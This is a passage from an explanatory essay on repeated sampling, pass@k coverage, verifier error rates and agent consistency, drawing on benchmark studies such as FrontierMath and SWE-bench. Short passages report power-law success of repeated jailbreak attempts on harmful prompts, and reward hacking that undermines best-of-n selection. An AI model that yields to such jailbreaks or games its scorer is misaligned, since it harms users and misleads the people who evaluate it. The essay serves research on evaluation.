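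A small average KL divergence doesn't show that sampling can match a model on every problem. If RL moved a model 50 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the rest, the average divergence would be just 0.5 nats. The model would look easy to match, but matching it might be impossible on the prompts that mattered.

Some direct evidence suggests that KL divergence is a worse predictor than coverage. In graph-reasoning experiments, Chen and colleagues saved copies of a model at different points in ordinary training and measured each copy's divergence from the data distribution. The divergence kept falling, but the model's coverage of the data sometimes got worse. The two measures predicted success about equally well with few samples. With many samples, coverage was clearly the better predictor, and the copy with the lowest KL divergence was not the best one to sample from.

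The success probability, p, is also an imperfect measure of what sampling can reach. It varies between problems, so an average of 8% may include some problems that the model solves half the time and others that it almost never solves. It also depends on the prompt, as the effect of "Okay" shows, so the model may fail to find correct answers because the prompt is bad. Small values of p are also hard to measure. If 1,000 attempts all fail, p is probably below 0.3%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and the second would require a million times as many samples.

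### Where the KL divergence still matters

Sometimes the goal is a whole pattern of behavior. Suppose a developer wants the style in the earlier example for its own sake, and accepts an answer only if at least 660 of its 1,000 word choices go the favored way. The base model would produce such an answer less than once in 10^22 samples. Here the success probability is roughly e^(−KL), which is far too small for sampling to work. The same applies to a tone or set of rules that must hold throughout a long conversation and that the base model follows only by chance.

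The divergence also matters for importance sampling, which estimates an RL-trained model's average behavior from base samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate result for rare events. The number of samples needed to estimate how often the trained model does something rare depends on how far the outputs in which it does so are from the base distribution. The divergence between the two models as a whole can be a poor guide to that number.

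Researchers also use KL divergence to study how training affects a model's other skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned models on new tasks and tested them on unrelated ones. The further a model had moved from the base on the new task, the more it tended to forget. Here they measured the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the base model's outputs. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. RL moved the models less than fine-tuning on fixed examples did, and the RL-trained models forgot less.

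*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, but a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. Using best-of-n at inference time avoids forgetting altogether.

A small KL divergence is a weaker safety guarantee than the bound on best-of-n, which makes any output at most n times as likely. If the base model does something harmful one time in a billion, a method with a KL divergence of 3.2 nats from the base model could in principle raise that frequency to about 18%. Best-of-64 has the same KL divergence but could raise it to at most 64 in a billion.

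## How many problems does a model solve at least once when it may try many times?

A model can solve many more problems at least once if it makes many attempts at each. In one 2024 experiment, increasing the attempts per problem from one to 250 raised the share solved from 16% to 56%. The gains usually slow down because the remaining problems are those that each attempt is least likely to solve. Coverage, the share of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) solved at least once, therefore depends on how the success probability p varies between problems, and the average p can be a poor guide to it.

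### From one attempt to 10,000

The 2024 experiment, reported by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues in *Large Language Monkeys*, used five benchmarks on which every attempt is either right or wrong. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, and MATH has harder ones. In MiniF2F, the model writes proofs for the proof checker Lean. CodeContests has programming competition problems with test cases. SWE-bench Lite has 300 real GitHub issues, and the model must edit the project's code so that its tests pass.

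On the first four benchmarks, the team drew 10,000 independent attempts per problem from two Llama 3 models. On SWE-bench Lite, they used the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per problem to save money, because each attempt is a whole session of searching and editing files. They also tried smaller and weaker models on MATH and CodeContests.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once |
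|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated sampling could also be cheap. With the same software tools, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. At DeepSeek's price, 250 attempts would cost $1.80 per issue.

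The MATH figure for Pythia calls for some caution because the team counted an attempt as correct if its final answer was right. Many of those answers are small whole numbers, so a weak model with only 160 million parameters will hit some of them by luck in 10,000 attempts. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem with Lean proofs. The Pythia models' complete failure on CodeContests may be due to their training data, which the team suspected contained less code than Llama's or Gemma's.

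These figures all measure coverage. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the lab behind the experiment, later pointed out that coverage helps a user only if the system can select a correct attempt.

To measure coverage at several values of k, the team didn't need a fresh batch of attempts for each one. If C of N attempts at a problem succeed, the estimate of pass@k is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

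which is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N include at least one success. A problem with one success in 250 attempts, for example, has an estimated pass@50 of 20%. The formula works only when k is no larger than N.

For the Llama and Gemma models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a roughly similar amount of coverage over several orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues found that a power law described most of the curves fairly well:

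−ln(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. Some curves fitted badly, including that of the smaller Llama model on MiniF2F.

When plotted against the logarithm of k, the curves for models of the same family had similar shapes, but the stronger models' curves lay further to the left. A stronger model's advantage is therefore like multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. If one attempt by the stronger model solves as many problems as ten by a weaker model in the same family, then a hundred attempts by the stronger model solve about as many as a thousand by the weaker one.

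### Why a benchmark takes so much longer than a problem

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law is puzzling. On a single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, by a constant factor with every extra attempt. Under a power law, the failure rate shrinks by a constant factor only each time the number of attempts doubles, which is far slower. (When few problems remain unsolved, −ln(coverage) is almost equal to the failure rate, so the two are interchangeable here.) When they reanalyzed the data on Pythia models and 128 MATH problems, they found that the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over all the problems followed a power law.

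Both can be true because p varies so much between problems. For example, a benchmark might have 100 problems: 50 easy ones that the model solves one time in 10, 30 medium ones that it solves one time in 1,000, and 20 hard ones that it solves one time in 100,000. The table gives the expected number of problems still unsolved.

| Attempts per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
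| 1 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 95 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 29.7 | 20.0 | 67 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 20.0 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 19.8 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 7 |

The number of unsolved problems in each group barely falls until the number of attempts approaches 1/p, then drops quickly. The total across groups falls much more steadily. From one attempt to 10,000, each tenfold increase removes between 29% and 41% of the remaining problems, which is close to a power law. Beyond 100,000 attempts, there is no harder group to keep the total up, and a million attempts would leave almost no problems unsolved.

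The power law can continue indefinitely only if there are always harder problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, then the average failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average failure rate also implies a power law in the distribution of difficulty.

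The intuition behind the theorem is that the problems still unsolved after k attempts are roughly those with p below 1/k. With this density, their share is proportional to (1/k)^b. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1, and doubling the attempts halves the number of failures. With b = 0.3, halving the failures takes ten times as many attempts, and cutting failures from 10% of the benchmark to 1% takes about 2,000 times as many. On a single problem, cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% takes only twice as many attempts.

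Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed repeated attempts to jailbreak several models with 159 harmful prompts. For most of the models, the failure rate of the attacks followed a power law, but for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B it fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded against that model within the available attempts, so none had a success probability close to zero.

A benchmark's average pass@1 is therefore a poor guide to the results of repeated sampling. DeepSeek's average on SWE-bench Lite was 15.9%, and 250 attempts left 44% of the issues unsolved. If it had had a 15.9% chance on every issue, 27 attempts would have been enough to solve 99% of them. An issue with a 2% chance per attempt would remain unsolved after 250 attempts less than 1% of the time, so nearly all of the unsolved issues must have had a smaller chance. Some may have had none. If a model has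 zero chance on 10% of the problems, its failure rate can't fall below 10%, however many attempts it makes.

### Predicting coverage from a few attempts

Developers would like to know pass@k for values of k too large to test. A company with hundreds of millions of users will see behavior, including jailbreaks, that never appears in a few hundred trial runs. Developers usually measure coverage for small k, plot it on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) show why this works badly in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The regression assumes that the points have independent errors of similar size, but the points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are related, and some are much noisier than others. Coverage on a benchmark also may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond those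 measured. In their tests, the fitted lines sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the problems.

It is better to estimate the distribution of p and calculate coverage from that. Schaeffer and colleagues had already done this, and on synthetic data with a known power law, their method estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the method consistently predicted too little coverage at large k because it gave too much weight to very hard problems. Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes and failures most likely. The predicted coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

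When α = 1, this average is k/(β + k). With β = 99, the model solves 1% of problems on the first attempt, 50% within 100 attempts and 91% within 1,000. If p were 1% on every problem, it would solve 63% within 100 attempts and more than 99.99% within 1,000. In general, α corresponds to the exponent b, so a smaller α means slower progress at large k.

Kazdan and colleagues also direct each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. This concentrates attempts on the hardest problems, because pass@100 depends far more on whether p is 0.01 or 0.0001 than on whether it is 0.25 or 0.75. They tested the method on stored data with 10,000 attempts at each problem in CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Using an average of between one and 100 attempts per problem, they predicted coverage at up to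 1,000 attempts more accurately than the earlier methods did.

Their test data limited what they could check. Ten thousand attempts can't measure a success probability much below one in 10,000, and the largest developers need forecasts for far more attempts than that. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, which excludes a model that learns from its earlier errors, and that every problem is solvable. A beta distribution gives no weight to p = 0 exactly, so the predicted coverage always approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, whatever the data.

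### GPT-5 tries FrontierMath 32 times

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) examines whether coverage approaches 100%. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress, and FrontierMath is its benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a model is very unlikely to guess one. The experiment used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and left out Tier 4, the hardest set.

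If coverage kept growing with the logarithm of the number of runs, as some evidence suggested, repeated sampling would eventually solve the whole benchmark. To test this, Epoch ran GPT-5 on each of the 290 problems 32 times. It intended to use the high reasoning setting, but a bug caused the runs to use medium, which Epoch thought made little difference.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of the benchmark | Gain from the last doubling |
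|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling, whereas logarithmic growth would have kept them constant. Continuing that pattern, Epoch expected another half a point from 64 runs and nothing after that, so it guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. The total would still end up at about 50% if each gain were instead 70% of the one before. But Epoch acknowledged that the data could also fit a curve that keeps growing very slowly forever.

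As a check, Epoch picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any run, and let GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that many of the 125 could be solved with a modest number of extra attempts, but doesn't rule it out. If a quarter of them had been solvable within 100 attempts, a random ten would still have included none of those about 5% of the time. The test could also easily miss small chances of success. If GPT-5 had a one-in-1,000 chance of solving each of the ten on each attempt, all 1,000 attempts would fail 37% of the time.

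Epoch made the same point with an imaginary ten-step problem in which GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. GPT-5 would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. Epoch would still count the problem as within reach, although GPT-5 would probably not solve it in either 32 or 132 runs. The 20 problems in the hard group of the earlier example need even more attempts. After 1,000 attempts at each, there is an 82% chance that none has been solved, but a million attempts at each would solve nearly all of them.

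Epoch then combined the GPT-5 runs with every other FrontierMath run it had, making 127 runs of models from several developers. Together they solved 165 problems, or 57%. The models solved many of the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system, added 14, probably because it was the only one that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure published results. It solved 27% of the problems in one run and 49% at least once in 16 runs.

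Epoch also tried to guess where the combined total would stop. Extending the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent added about seven points, and Epoch allowed another six for all the other models. Assuming that none of these gains would overlap, it arrived at a ceiling of 70%. It also allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% of the benchmark probably out of reach of the models of October 2025.

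### A single attempt in 2026

Later models soon solved, in a single attempt, problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 of its runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same version of Tiers 1–3, or about 145 problems. GPT-5 had failed at least 11 or so of these in every run. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all 290 problems and to the solutions of 237. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, but the second group is small and the difference was not statistically significant.

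A score of 50% is below the 57% that earlier models had reached together, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 Pro solved any problem new to AI. Results on the harder Tier 4 give clearer evidence that later models solved new problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in all. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that no earlier model had solved four of those, so the other eleven had each been solved at least once before. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38% on Tier 4, but GPT-5.4 added only one problem that was new to AI. Much of the improvement in single-attempt scores therefore came from more reliably solving problems that models could already solve sometimes.

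Epoch then corrected the benchmark. In May 2026 it announced, on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and it published a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had errors and that every model scored higher on the new version, though the rankings changed little. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model at the time, scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on the corrected Tier 4. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a score of 98% on Tier 4.

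The later model's 87% in one try and Epoch's guess of a 70% ceiling describe different tests, so the higher score does not show that the model passed the ceiling. When the answer key is wrong, a model can solve a problem on every attempt and never get credit for it. More sampling does not help, and the problem looks like one the model cannot solve. Brown and colleagues found a small case of this on GSM8K, where the larger Llama model could not reach 100% because one of the official answers was wrong. On FrontierMath the effect could have been large. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and five deleted ones, together 43% of the original 300.

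How much of the old ceiling came from these errors depends on which problems they affected. The new version of Tiers 1–3 has about 170 problems that needed no correction. Models had solved 165 problems by October 2025, which could include nearly all of these. In that case, the models of 2025 had together already solved almost every sound problem, and Claude Fable 5's 87% came from better reliability and a better answer key. But an error in a problem doesn't always change a model's answer, so models may also have solved many of the flawed problems. If so, more of the sound problems were still unsolved in 2025, and more of the 87% reflects new ability. Running GPT-5 another 32 times on the corrected problems would largely settle the question.

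We could learn little about RL even from a clean comparison. Epoch's ceiling applied to the models of October 2025, however many times they ran, and Epoch expected newer models to score 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5 had already been trained with RL, so its coverage is not that of a base model. The newer models also differ from GPT-5 in more than RL, since OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training, the initial training on text, as well as on RL. Better pre-training can raise p on a problem before RL begins, perhaps from one in a million to one in ten. To separate the two effects, we would have to compare a base model with an RL-trained version of the same model, and even that comparison can miss problems that the base model solves very rarely.

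## Why does solving a task once in many tries not make a model reliable?

A model that solves a task once in many tries is useful only if someone can tell which try succeeded. Without a dependable checker, the user may receive one of the failures, and extra samples soon stop helping. A checker that sometimes accepts wrong outputs works worst on the tasks that need the most samples, because wrong outputs far outnumber right ones on those tasks. Coverage, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in many tries, is also a poor guide to whether an agent that runs the same task every day will succeed every day.

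### Voting settles on the most common answer

Suppose a model answers a math problem correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and otherwise gives wrong answers that rarely repeat. At least one of ten samples will be correct 97% of the time. But if the developer can't check answers and delivers the most common one (majority voting), more samples make the result worse. The delivered answer is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 11% of the time with 100, and less than 0.01% of the time with 1,000.

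As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Coverage approaches a higher limit, the share of problems that the model ever gets right. In stored samples from a small Llama model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy leveled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

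That was still much better than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but its wrong answers often differed from one another, so the correct one could win with far fewer than half the votes.

The gap between coverage (the share of problems solved in at least one try) and voting accuracy shrinks when the problems are easy for the model. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K samples, coverage was close to 100% for both Llama 3 models, and voting accuracy was 87% for the smaller model and 97% for the larger one. On the harder MATH problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports about 43% voting accuracy and 98% coverage for the smaller model.

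Bay and Yearick also derive a correlation ceiling, which limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's average score. Attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result because some problems are easy and others are hard. If the correlation between two attempts is ρ, then n attempts per problem estimate the benchmark average as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts, which never exceeds 1/ρ. In Brown and colleagues' data, ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at a problem gave about as much information about the average as two independent ones. Someone who wants a better estimate of the average should therefore add problems. The ceiling does not limit selection, because the attempts at any one problem were practically independent. Voting stalled only because the most common answer was wrong.

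A learned scorer can beat voting by picking a correct answer that appears only once, but its accuracy also levels off. As n grows, best-of-n selects outputs from the very top of the score range, and Iyengar proves that its accuracy approaches the share of those outputs that are correct. Reward hacking can keep that share low. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that in the typical set, accuracy at ten samples was already within about three points of its best.

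### Rare correct answers are the hardest to pick

In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve geometry problems with numerical answers, and trained another copy as a verifier. On their main test set of 441 hard problems, a single sample was right 24% of the time. Going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of a vote weighted by the verifier's scores rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

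Selection failed mostly where the correct answer turned up only once or twice among the 16 samples:

| Correct answers among the 16 | Accuracy of a random pick | Accuracy of the highest verifier score | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 15% | 5% |
| Two | 13% | 27% | 14% |
| Three or more | 46% | 68% | 76% |

The verifier does better than chance in every row, but when only one answer is correct, it picks a wrong one about 85% of the time. Weighted voting is worse at finding a lone correct answer, because a wrong answer that appears several times can outvote it. Problems that become solvable only after many samples probably belong in the first row.

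Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky. GPT-5.4, acting as a critic, examined one solution with the right final number for each of 195 problems and judged that only 12 followed from the given facts. Human reviewers checked 20 of these verdicts and agreed with all of them. The critic may sometimes have been too strict, since about 12% of its rejections involved facts about the diagram that the text left open. Even so, many of these solutions probably contained bad reasoning that a check of the final number would miss.

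Better selectors can close much of the gap when correct answers are common. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and language-model judges and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. It bases these estimates mainly on how often they agree with one another, so it needs few labeled answers. With 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over four benchmarks, the first answer was right 68.4% of the time, the majority vote 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. Coverage was 91.9%.

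Weaver had trouble on a set of competition problems where few of the sampled answers were correct. Its results also seem to vary with the question set. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a larger set of 646 GPQA questions, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct only about 43% of the time, which was worse than relying on a single call to a judge.

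Selection worked well in one recent test on software. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. Language-model critics filtered the patches, and a model then compared the remaining ones in pairs. A single attempt per issue succeeded on 67.0% of them, and at least one of the eight patches succeeded on 79.0%. The selected patch succeeded on 76.4%, which is more than three-quarters of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

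The information available to the selector also matters. In another experiment, the team kept the same set of patches from a Qwen model but gave the comparing model access to the whole code base, and the share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The team also proves that high coverage alone gives a selector no information about which output is right. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as tests, a proof checker or a judge that knows the subject.

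### What a flawed verifier does to rare successes

Many systems keep sampling until a verifier accepts an output, and then deliver it. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, the verifier accepts every correct output, and it accepts a wrong output with probability f, the false-acceptance rate. Each attempt then has three possible results. It is correct and accepted with probability p, wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise rejected, in which case the system tries again. The delivered output is the first accepted one, so the chance that it is correct is

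accuracy = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With a false-acceptance rate of 5%, this works well for common successes and very badly for rare ones:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Accuracy with f = 5% | Average attempts before an acceptance | Highest f that allows 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 1 in 21 |
| 10% | 69% | 7 | 1 in 81 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 | 1 in 890 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 1 in 9,000 |
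| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 20 | 1 in 9 million |

A model with a 0.1% success rate needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce a correct output. But the search typically ends after about 20 attempts, because a wrong output passes the check first.

Drawing more samples doesn't fix this. Iyengar analyzes the case where a developer draws a fixed number of samples and delivers one at random from those the verifier accepts. Accuracy rises with the number of samples towards the value in the formula but never exceeds it. If the verifier accepts only a fraction τ of correct outputs, the limit falls to τp/(τp + (1 − p)f).

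Rejecting correct outputs does the most harm when the model gets only one attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a filter based on a language model's judgment cut the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%.

If p = e^(−d), a success takes about e^d attempts, and by the formula, 90% accuracy requires a false-acceptance rate below about e^(−d)/9. As d grows, the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially, while the verifier's tolerable error rate shrinks exponentially. For the earlier 20-step task, the verifier could accept at most about one in nine million wrong outputs.

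Real verifiers are often far worse than that. Iyengar compared the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a much more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by false-acceptance rate was almost the same as the ranking by accuracy. Strong models presumably make subtler mistakes that simple tests miss. So a developer who switches to a better model has to measure the verifier's error rate again.

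Language-model judges made even more mistakes on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. A judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, fewer than 2% of the accepted answers would be correct.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so extra checks help less than they would if their errors were independent. Six independent checks, each with a false-acceptance rate of 5%, would let through only one wrong output in 64 million, and the number of checks needed would grow only with the logarithm of 1/p. But a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 51% to 53%. On GPQA the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine judgments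 raised final accuracy by 4.8 points when the model had 64 attempts.

Some work has no good checker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between paired AI safety research proposals and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. The test had only 92 pairs, so 60% is about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports that newer models scored near or below chance.

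A judge that is right only 60% of the time gets very little out of a large number of samples. Suppose a model writes 1,024 proposals and the judge picks the winner in a knockout tournament of ten rounds. Sampling makes it up to 1,024 times as likely that a rare, excellent idea is among the proposals. But if the judge has a 60% chance of preferring that idea in each round, the idea survives all ten only 0.6% of the time, so it is only about six times as likely to be delivered as with a single proposal. With a judge that is right 77% of the time, it is about 75 times as likely. The 60% and 77% figures are averages over all pairs of proposals, and an excellent idea may be easier to recognize than these averages imply.

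### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles refunds or updates a database has to succeed repeatedly. Pass^k measures this reliability as the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k for that task is p^k, and a benchmark's pass^k is the average of p^k over its tasks.

Two models with the same pass@1 can differ enormously on this measure:

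| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Retries can help only the model that solves every task half the time. With a reliable checker and up to eight attempts per request, it would complete 99.6% of requests, averaging about two attempts each. It would complete eight requests in a row 97% of the time. Without a checker, it would still fail half the time, and nobody would know which answers were wrong.

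Retries don't help a model that always solves the same half of the tasks. Its failures may be easier to work around than unpredictable ones, though, because users can learn which tasks to give it.

If the checker is reliable, long runs of success need few extra attempts. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a system must allow about ln(k/δ)/ln(1/(1 − p)) attempts per request to complete k requests in a row with probability 1 − δ. At p = 50%, 17 attempts per request give a 99% chance of completing 1,000 requests in a row.

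Real models fall between the two in the table. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a benchmark where agents deal with simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but it solved only about 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. That second figure would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if the model had always solved the same tasks.

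### How consistent are agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured consistency for a wider range of models. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks in one part of GAIA, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

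One measure of an agent's consistency scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of five attempts that succeed, and then averages the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all the attempts succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

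Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores the 15 agents from 0.55 to 0.87 on outcome consistency. An earlier version of the study reported lower scores because an error in the formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results.

With five attempts per task, these scores translate directly into how often two attempts at the same task have different results: the rate is 0.625 times the distance between the score and 1. It ranges from about 8% for the most consistent agent to 28% for the least. Combined with the accuracy figures, this gives rough values of pass^2 and pass@2:

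| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Both of two attempts succeed | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least consistent of the 15 | 50% | 0.55 | 36% | 64% |
| Another with similar accuracy | 50% | 0.67 | 40% | 60% |
| Most accurate of the 15 | 80% | 0.85 | 75% | 85% |

A model that has a 50% chance of solving each task would have 25% and 75% in the last two columns, and one that always solves the same half of the tasks would have 50% in both. The two agents with 50% accuracy are about midway between these cases. A second attempt would add only about five points to the most accurate agent's score, even with a perfect checker, because most of its failures were on tasks that it failed repeatedly.

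Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless consider outcome consistency low, and it is low for an agent that works without supervision. A customer whose refund request succeeds in only one attempt out of ten has reason to complain. They also found that overall reliability, which combines consistency with several other measures, had improved much less than accuracy over two years of model releases. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

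Outcome consistency alone looks somewhat better. The four most accurate agents scored between 0.81 and 0.87, while the other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.80. The gap is partly arithmetic, because the outcomes of an agent that nearly always succeeds can't vary much.

The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them very small, with a single software setup for each. The team set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero where possible. A system that relies on repeated sampling would use a higher temperature, which would probably make its attempts more varied. That could raise pass@k and lower pass^k.

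Agents are also poor at telling when they should try again, so their own confidence is a weak substitute for a verifier. After each task, the team asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The most accurate agent gave a success a higher confidence rating than a failure only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best figure for any agent was 75%.

Consistency should be harder to achieve on longer tasks. If each step fails independently with the same probability, completing a ten-step task five times in a row is as hard as completing a 50-step task once. There is little direct evidence on this. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks. Average pass@1 fell from 76% on tasks that would take a person under five minutes to 52% on tasks that would take over two hours. Pass^k can't exceed pass@1, so it was at most 52% on the longest tasks,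 but the study doesn't show how much lower it was. The task lengths are also largely their own estimates.

The number of steps seems to matter more than the time a person would need. On software tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest. On document processing tasks, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions, while software tasks of similar length take 15 to 25.

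Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models' results vary more on long tasks, and they interpret this as a sign of capability. Most of this extra variation follows from the lower success rate. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it more than doubles when p falls from 93% to 83%.

### When verified retries do work

Retries turn high coverage into reliable results when the verifier almost never accepts a wrong output, the model has a reasonable chance of success on each attempt, and failed attempts do no damage. An agent can discard a bad proof or a bad patch made to a copy of the code, but it can't take back an email it has already sent.

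Formal proofs come closest to meeting all these conditions. A proof checker such as Lean accepts practically no invalid proofs, so f is close to zero and an accepted proof is almost certainly valid, however small p is. If the attempts run out, the system can report that it found no proof instead of delivering a bad one. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the theorem someone wanted to prove, because Lean checks only the formal version.

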